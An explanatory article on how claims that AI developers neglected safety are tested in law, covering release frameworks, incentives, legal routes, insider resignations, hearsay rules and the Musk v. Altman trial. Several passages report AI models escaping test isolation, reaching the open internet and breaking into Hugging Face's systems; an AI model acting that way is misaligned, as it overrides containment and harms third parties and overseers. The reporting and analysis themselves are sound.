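# Neglected safety concerns at AI labs and how such allegations are proven in court

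## What has to be proved, and to whom

Companies that build advanced AI systems test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and managers then decide whether the results allow the release. Allegations that a company neglected safety are about that decision. Since 2024, employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have made such allegations in open letters, resignations, testimony and lawsuits. They usually allege that someone on the staff saw a danger, managers knew about it, and the company went ahead to keep its release date.

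*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent example at OpenAI. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Both accounts reached the public through the press, and neither was given under oath. A court would have to know which legal claim she was making before it could test them, because the launch, the warning and the dismissal raise different questions.

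### How a company decides to release a model

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

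OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the steps in unusual detail. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed a threshold. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold opens a new route to such harm. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower study by experts. If it has crossed one, staff compile a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, what protections exist against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release or ask for more testing or stronger protections.

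The group's recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse a decision where necessary, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns.

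Anthropic divides the work differently but also leaves the decision to executives. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any plans that depend on it. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

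So at either company, "managers overruled the safety team" can describe the process working as written. Anyone alleging neglect also has to find out what information the decision-makers had and why they decided as they did. The process should leave records of both. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European rules and SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. The framework commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

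A litigant also has to establish which rules applied at the time of the alleged conduct. OpenAI's rules changed repeatedly during 2026. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior managers, including the head of safety, would review that documentation, and that each could veto the run. The 2025 framework gives the Safety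 Advisory Group no such power, although the proposed veto covers training runs and not releases.

### What competition does to the decision

A company that delays a model loses sales and may lose staff who want to work on the leading system. If it releases a dangerous model, part of the harm falls on users and strangers. Economists call this an externality, and it can tilt a company's decision toward release even when the company estimates the risks honestly.

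Suppose a month's delay would cost a company *B* and remove a probability *P* of an accident causing harm *L*. Counting everyone's losses, the delay is worthwhile when *B* < *P* × *L*. But the company expects to bear only a share *s* of the harm, through damages and lost reputation, so delay is in its own interest only when *B* < *s* × *P* × *L*. In an invented example, a delay costs $50 million and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so waiting makes sense. But a company that would pay for a third of that harm faces an expected loss of about $33 million, so releasing on time is cheaper for it. The company can reach this decision without anyone being reckless or misreading the tests. Tighter competition raises *B*, which widens the gap between the cost of delay and the company's expected loss.

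Rivalry also weakens the case for waiting because a pause by one company may not remove the danger if another releases a similar model. Anthropic gives this as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry because, it argues, if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delay when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully,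 and stays more protective than the rival. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among developers, combined with government measures to change their incentives.

Those documents are good evidence that the companies recognise the pressure, but poor evidence that they gave in to it on any particular release, and the events of summer 2026 suggest the opposite. In July, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its work on Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning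 run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A defence lawyer would present all this as proof that the company puts safety ahead of its schedule. A plaintiff's lawyer would reply that the pause came after a break-in, and that a pause in August is weak evidence about a release in another month.

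### Four claims that people run together

"They knew it was dangerous and shipped it anyway" packs several claims into one sentence. Each needs its own evidence.

**The product was dangerous.** This claim concerns the model and its safeguards, regardless of what anyone believed about them. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is not enough to prove it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The rating establishes what the model can do, but whether the released product was unsafe also depends on the protections around it.

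A plaintiff may have to prove that the company knew about the danger. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. For some claims, it is enough that the company should have known, so a test that staff skipped can matter as much as one the model failed. If a claim requires intent, the plaintiff usually has to show that the warning reached someone involved in the decision, and an engineer's message that never left the team may not be enough.

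**The company failed to take reasonable care.** The test is what a careful company would have done with the same information. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, expressed this as a formula: a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. This is the earlier inequality without the share *s*. Under negligence law, a company must count harm to strangers as if it were its own, but the law achieves this imperfectly because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. What rivals do is relevant but not decisive. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lacking working radios, though most of their competitors had none either, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind.

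**The company punished or misled someone.** This kind of allegation concerns how the company treated a person who spoke up, or customers and investors who relied on its statements. The executive dismissed in January would have to prove why OpenAI dismissed her and that the law protected what she had said. The second is often harder to prove because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. She would not have to prove that the product she opposed would have hurt a child. Likewise, the parents of an injured user could not prove that the product caused the injury just by showing that the company had punished a critic.

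### The main legal routes

American law has no general claim for neglecting AI safety. A plaintiff has to fit the facts into an existing claim, and that claim determines who may sue and how much they must prove. The ordinary civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Some issues require clear and convincing evidence, meaning highly probable. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The table gives the usual rules, with California's where they matter most.

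| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Who may bring it | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused an injury | The injured person, or the family after a death | Preponderance; for punitive damages in California, clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud |
| Product liability | A defect in the design or warnings caused an injury; many states require no proof of carelessness for a design defect | The injured person, or the family after a death | Preponderance, with the same exception for punitive damages |
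| Consumer protection | An unfair practice, or a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers who lost money | Usually preponderance |
| Retaliation | The worker made a report that the law protects, and the employer punished the worker because of it | The worker; under some laws, a labour agency | Preponderance for the worker; a California employer may then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless |
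| Securities fraud | A false or misleading statement on an important matter, made knowingly or recklessly, on which investors relied and lost money | Investors who bought or sold the securities; the Securities and Exchange Commission, without having to show reliance or loss | Preponderance; beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case |
| Breach of charitable trust | People in charge of assets meant for a charitable purpose used them for something else | Mainly the state attorney general; sometimes directors or others with a special interest | Usually preponderance |
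| Regulatory enforcement | The company broke a specific duty; under SB 53, for example, it failed to follow its own published framework or to report a critical safety incident | The authority that the statute names; for SB 53 penalties, only California's attorney general | Usually preponderance |

Product liability claims raise a preliminary dispute over whether a chatbot is a "product" or a service, because different rules apply to services. Charitable trust is among the claims because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, relied on this theory in his suit against the company.

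The same memo can be strong evidence for one legal claim and almost useless for another. Suppose an internal memo reads "we have not finished testing for self-harm, but the launch date stands". In a negligence case brought by a user's family, it bears directly on whether the company took reasonable care. In a securities case, it matters if the company was telling investors that testing was complete. In a retaliation case, it helps the worker who wrote it show that they gave a warning, but they still have to connect that warning to their dismissal.

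### From complaint to verdict

A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and makes legal claims based on them. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups filed one, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported for the Associated Press that the groups want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The groups cite documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about the technology. A defendant in California has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so early coverage of a case relies mostly on the plaintiff's account.

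Filing a complaint does not prove its allegations, but it does require meeting a low standard. The lawyer who signs the complaint vouches that its factual claims have support, or probably will once the evidence comes in, and risks a penalty for inventing them.

Defendants usually respond first with a motion to dismiss, which California state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. Courts make this assumption because the company holds most of the documents at this point, and few plaintiffs could sue if they had to prove their case before seeing them. The judge does not accept bare conclusions such as "the company acted recklessly", and federal courts require enough specific facts to make the claim plausible. Fraud claims need more detail, and investors must plead facts that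 support a strong inference of intent or recklessness. When journalists report that a judge has "allowed" a claim about AI safety, they often mean only that the judge found the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true.

Suits over disasters that have not happened are especially vulnerable to dismissal. Negligence law compensates people for injuries they have already suffered, and federal courts will hear a case only if the plaintiff has an actual or imminent injury. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could easily sue over a catastrophe before it happens. A judge could dismiss such a case without deciding whether the danger is real, so a dismissal for lack of injury would not show that the companies' safety work was adequate.

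A surviving case moves to discovery, in which each side can make the other hand over documents, answer written questions and send witnesses to depositions, where they testify under oath before trial. Discovery is often decisive for allegations of neglected safety, because the company holds the test results, the review committee's advice and the messages about release dates. Much of this material stays out of public view because judges routinely let companies mark trade secrets as confidential.

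Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The plaintiff can no longer rely on the complaint and must point to evidence that a court could admit. The judge reads that evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for that side. If the safety lead testifies that she warned the chief executive and the chief executive denies it, the judge does not choose between them but sends the dispute to trial. Witnesses are cross-examined there, and a jury, or for some claims a judge alone, decides whom to believe. This is the first finding on the contested facts, and an appeal court may still overturn the result.

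Few civil cases get that far. Companies often settle without admitting fault, and an employment contract may require private arbitration. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a settlement reflects weak facts, embarrassing documents or the cost of lawyers.

### When overruling an objection is reasonable

A developer with a large safety staff will have heard objections to almost every major release. If something later goes wrong, the objection that predicted it looks obvious, and people forget the ones that came to nothing. An employee who rates the danger higher than most colleagues may turn out to be right, but neither that disagreement nor agreement among managers is evidence of whether the company was careful.

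Two competent reviewers could read the same measurements and, in good faith, recommend different things. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February, on a page recording its policy's history, that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed one threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

Departures from procedure need similar care. On the same page, Anthropic lists lapses under its first policy, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these posed minimal risk. The delay seems trivial, but the weaker tests deserve more attention because a test that fails to draw out an ability can make a dangerous model look safe. The company's admission proves both lapses, but any resulting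 danger would need separate evidence.

The record made at the time usually matters more than the objection itself. A company is in a strong position if the objection reached the decision-maker, who asked for another test or narrowed the release, then wrote down why the remaining risk was acceptable. Its position is much weaker if managers fixed the launch date first and cut the tests to fit, or if the reasons were written down only after the harm.

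## Public warnings, resignations and open letters

The public usually learns of a safety dispute inside an AI company from someone who has just left it. These former employees are not speaking under oath, and most mix what they saw at work with predictions about where AI is heading. A lawyer can request documents to check whether managers refused a team computing power, but documents cannot settle whether AI might kill everyone by 2030.

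### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quoted the line two years later.

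Another statement in the same thread is more useful to an investigator because Leike was well placed to know whether it was true. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in the preceding months. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received close to the 20% OpenAI had pledged. Even if that is right, OpenAI may not have broken the pledge, because it had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. Chief executive Sam Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it.

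Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April, said in August that only about 16 remained of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his count and his view that safety-minded people were "being increasingly marginalized", though he acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder, who had written that he was not leaving over any lack of support for safety research and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to it. The headcount therefore does not show how many people left over safety concerns, as Leike did.

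OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the danger to humanity was overhyped and AGI was still decades away. Their objection is to the forecasts, so it has little bearing on whether Leike's team got its computing power.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They wrote that companies knew more about the risks of their systems than they were required to disclose, that confidentiality agreements kept staff from telling anyone outside, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little help because they focus on illegal conduct. They asked companies to stop using contracts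 to silence criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

The letter does not mention any skipped test or any model released too early. It is therefore weak evidence of neglect, but better evidence that some staff felt unable to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

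### The February 2026 departures

Two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, presented both as leaving with warnings about risk, though their complaints were quite different. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He may have been describing something he witnessed, but he gave no example that anyone could check. Anthropic thanked him for his work and noted that he had not been its head of safety.

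Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in a *New York Times* essay. She feared that ad revenue would put pressure on OpenAI to exploit what users had confided to ChatGPT. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's stated rules but worried about later ones, so she was predicting the effect of incentives rather than alleging that OpenAI had broken its rules. OpenAI said it would label ads clearly and keep them from influencing answers.

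OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that month, after 16 months. The company later put its safety teams under a research executive when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, according to The Next Web. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics thought a team inside the research division would have less power to delay a product. Records of launches that safety staff tried to stop, before and after the change, might show which view is right.

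### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported his central charge, that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views within two days.

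The next day, in an interview that received much less attention, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was worried about what would come later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". Readers of his original warning, the most widely read by an insider to date, might assume he had witnessed such compromises. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his not having seen any is limited evidence that none occurred. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but never fake.

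Two current Anthropic employees backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) described Hubinger as confirming Coxon's "allegations". Hubinger confirmed that people at the company hold these fears and that the technical problem remains unsolved, but he did not say that anyone had overruled a safety review.

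Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Some journalists thought Coxon had overstated his case. He had written that no other human activity was as dangerous, but Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* named a nuclear-armed state's ongoing war and greenhouse gas emissions as comparable dangers. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Forecasts like that one have a poor record on dates. But Marks could also point out that models from more than one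 developer had already broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems that summer.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action after the post, which is evidence that it was influential but not that it was accurate. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, listed proposals that ranged from a mandatory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, and found little urgency among House leaders. A senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune backed a bill that would let federal regulators require safety tests and block models posing catastrophic risks.

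### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October Coxon appeared voluntarily before all 51 members of the New York City Council. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) takes its title from Coxon's forecast.

The three witnesses also made narrower claims. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at the companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. His claim is about current practice, and he had worked there until the previous month. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he must have learned this from someone else or from a published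 account.

Turner's claim was the most specific. He had tried to stop a Google contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures. Google signed, he said, while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. He has direct knowledge of what he sent, but may have learned the state of the review from colleagues. If he is right, Google signed the contract without waiting for its staff's advice, as people allege AI companies do with model releases. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that a Google spokesperson declined to comment before the hearing.

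Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified, and stressed their companies' attention to safety. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did not know whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20% and did not think it mattered, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Neither Dwyer's answer nor Coxon's forecast concerned a particular safety decision.

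### Do staff trust internal channels?

A public resignation would be a stronger sign that something had gone badly wrong if most employees trusted their company's internal reporting system. People might go public over ordinary disagreements if hardly anyone trusted it. A good survey would help to show how much employees trust the system.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, designed a survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Responses are anonymous, so AIWI screens participants by recruiting through verified entry points, asking questions that only staff would find trivial, and looking for odd patterns in how people complete the form. These checks may keep impostors out, but they don't make the sample representative, because employees who distrust their employer have more reason to take part. AIWI has promised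 a report, but until it supplies numbers, the only evidence is anecdotal. For example, one employee told the group that even asking about the reporting procedure felt uncomfortable, and another expected subtle consequences for using it.

The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 directors, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories between October 2023 and January 2024. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that 54% of those who had used a whistleblowing channel said they had faced pressure not to. EY gave no details of the pressure, and the result is not specific to AI companies.

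AIWI has also collected six named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders raising concerns about AI. In most cases, the person raised the concern internally first and went outside the company only after that failed. This counts against the idea that insiders rush to the press. However, the cases cannot show how often internal channels fail, because an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had no reason to go outside and would not be included.

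### Who speaks and who stays silent

Public warnings are a biased sample of what employees think. People who think their employer is reckless are more likely to leave than people who think it is careful, and more likely to post about it when they do. Employees who think the safety process is adequate rarely say so publicly. Journalists narrow the sample further by covering the most alarming letters. A reader who judged a company only by its public resignations would overestimate how many of its staff think it is negligent.

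Hiring also partly explains why Hubinger and others at Anthropic take extinction seriously. The company has always presented itself as the safety-minded developer, so it presumably attracts people who already fear AI. Outsiders worry too, but less. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

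Other pressures also keep people quiet. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that OpenAI's staff mostly work at will, meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose large future payouts. OpenAI's reporting channels also run through the legal team that would defend the company. Until May 2024, departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned. Friendship can also discourage people from speaking, since attacking a company's safety work means attacking the people who do it. Kokotajlo still had friends on those teams when he spoke. He also thought that staff tend to reach the conclusions their incentives favour. If he is right, some staff report nothing because they have talked themselves out of their concerns.

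Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is a reason to believe he is sincere, though not that he is right. He still holds equity in OpenAI. A bill before the New York council would pay whistleblowers part of any fine. This could encourage people with real evidence to come forward, but it could also let defence lawyers suggest that they did so for the money.

Confidentiality agreements can also make warnings less specific. An employee can usually say "I fear the company is moving too fast" without breaking an agreement, but saying "we dropped the second round of biological tests on this model" might expose them to a lawsuit. So someone who gives a vague warning may be withholding details for fear of being sued, or may have no details to give.

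### How far a resignation should move a reader

All the numbers in this rough calculation are invented. Suppose that one in five developers cut short a required safety test last year to meet a launch date. The base rate, meaning the reader's estimate before hearing from anyone, is then 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose a researcher then resigns with a general warning about the race to build AI. Perhaps 60% of developers that cut a test would see such a resignation within the year, but so would 40% of those that didn't, because large companies employ many people who fear AI. The warning is 1.5 times as likely if the company cut the test, so the odds that it did rise from 0.25 to 0.375, or from a probability of 20% to about 27%. The absence of a resignation would also have been weak evidence, lowering the probability only to about 14%.

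A specific complaint is stronger evidence. Suppose a departing employee has an 8% chance of publicly naming the skipped test if the company did skip it, and a 2% chance of making the same claim, by mistake or out of malice, if it didn't. One such complaint multiplies the odds that the company skipped the test by four, which raises the estimated probability from 20% to 50%. Three complaints from people who each saw the schedule themselves multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the estimate from 20% to 94%. But if the second and third people were only repeating what the first told them, their complaints add almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 50%.

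A long list of signatures can be weaker evidence under this calculation than it looks. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (Willison, 2026). Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement does not accuse anyone of skipping anything, so the signatures barely change the estimated probability that a lab skipped a particular test.

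### Why a court usually excludes these statements

If a plaintiff offered Leike's post to prove that OpenAI neglected safety, OpenAI's lawyers would object that it was hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side had no chance to cross-examine the speaker. Leike could testify in person, but only about things he knew directly, such as his requests for computing power and the answers he received. A judge might not let him offer his conclusion about "shiny products."

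The hearsay rule has a large exception for a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. Under the federal rule, an employee's remark counts as the company's if it concerned the employee's job and was made while they still worked there. A former employee's post falls outside the rule, so Hubinger's and Marks's comments could be easier to use against Anthropic than Coxon's. Marks's might be admitted even though they were written in a personal capacity. California's state courts are stricter and generally require that the company authorised the person to speak for it on the subject. Amodei's signature on a public letter would be much easier to admit there than a researcher's thread.

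Coxon also wrote that executives who sound measured in the press express fear privately, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His post is an out-of-court statement that reports other out-of-court statements, and a court would need a reason to admit each one. If he testified about a conversation he took part in, only the executive's words would need a hearsay exception, and the rule for a party's own statements might provide it.

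His council testimony would not automatically be admissible either. Courts sometimes admit earlier testimony from a witness who is no longer available, but the opposing party normally must have had an opportunity and a similar motive to question that witness. In New York, the questions came from council members, not Anthropic's lawyers. Lawyers can still use the record to compare what a witness said then with what the witness says later. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* contains over ten hours of proceedings and 106 speakers. Anthropic could make the same comparison with Coxon's interview if he ever testified that he had watched the company cut corners.

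A plaintiff can also use a warning to prove something other than the truth of what it says. In an injury case, an earlier complaint may help prove notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known of a danger before the harm. The complaint must have reached the company in time and described roughly the danger that caused the harm. For example, a post about human extinction would be unlikely to put a company on notice that its chatbot was mishandling conversations about suicide.

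Public statements are most useful at the start of a case, when lawyers are deciding whom to question and which documents to demand.

| Claim | How the speaker could know | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Leike: his team struggled to get computing power | Co-led the team | The team's requests, managers' replies and usage logs; testimony from whoever allocated the computing power |
| Coxon: staff barely check AI-written code | Worked at both companies, on pre-training | Code-review records, especially for safety systems; the engineers who approved the changes |
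| Kokotajlo: OpenAI took days to notice its agents' escape | Second-hand, since he left in 2024 | Security alerts and the incident timeline; the staff on duty |
| Turner: Google signed before the review of his terms was finished | Sent the terms himself; may have heard about the review from others | His message to Hassabis, reviewers' comments and the signing date; the policy staff involved |

A request for six months of one team's computing logs is much harder to refuse than a request for everything a company has ever written about safety, which a judge will not order. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a former employee from answering questions under subpoena, even if it keeps them from talking to a reporter. At a deposition, a lawyer can ask Leike how much computing power he requested, who refused it and what reason they gave.

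## Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Lawyers asked OpenAI's former leaders such questions in Elon Musk's suit against the company, formally *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. No earlier case had tested insiders' accounts of safety at a frontier developer so fully in public. The witnesses testified under oath, and opposing lawyers could challenge them and confront them with documents. But the case was about a charity's money, so the lawyers pursued safety only where it helped their arguments about that money.

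### What Musk claimed

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in federal court in August 2024, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman had turned the charity into a business that enriched them. Three claims reached the jury: that the defendants had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly profited at Musk's expense, and that Microsoft, a major investor, had helped with the breach.

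None of these claims required proof that OpenAI had neglected safety. In a January ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted that the founders had agreed "safety should be a first-class requirement" (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw, 2026). But Musk said he had attached two other conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it make its technology open source. He could therefore have won or lost regardless of how well OpenAI reviewed its models for safety. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge told the lawyers, according to Fortune (2026).

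Safety came up mainly through the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, which the board reversed within a week. A magistrate judge had ruled the dismissal relevant, and Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes the trial judge as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

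Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of OpenAI's recent for-profit conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also controls a competitor, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and could gain from any damage to OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the real purpose of the suit was to hurt a competitor. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how they suggested in cross-examination that Musk's fears about AI grew whenever someone else was in charge of it. Musk also admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

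This gave jurors reasons to doubt Musk's motives but little information about OpenAI's safety reviews. Musk had left the board in February 2018, so he could not describe from his own experience what happened there in 2023. His lawyers needed witnesses who had been at the company then.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 May the jury watched a video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal committee that reviewed models before release. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "No," according to The Verge (2026).

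Murati heard Altman's statement, then checked it with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Kwon's account differed. Murati could testify from direct knowledge that the two accounts conflicted, but she had not heard what Kwon or his staff told Altman. She could infer that Altman's account was false because Kwon was better placed to know what the lawyers had decided. Kwon would be a better witness on what they decided.

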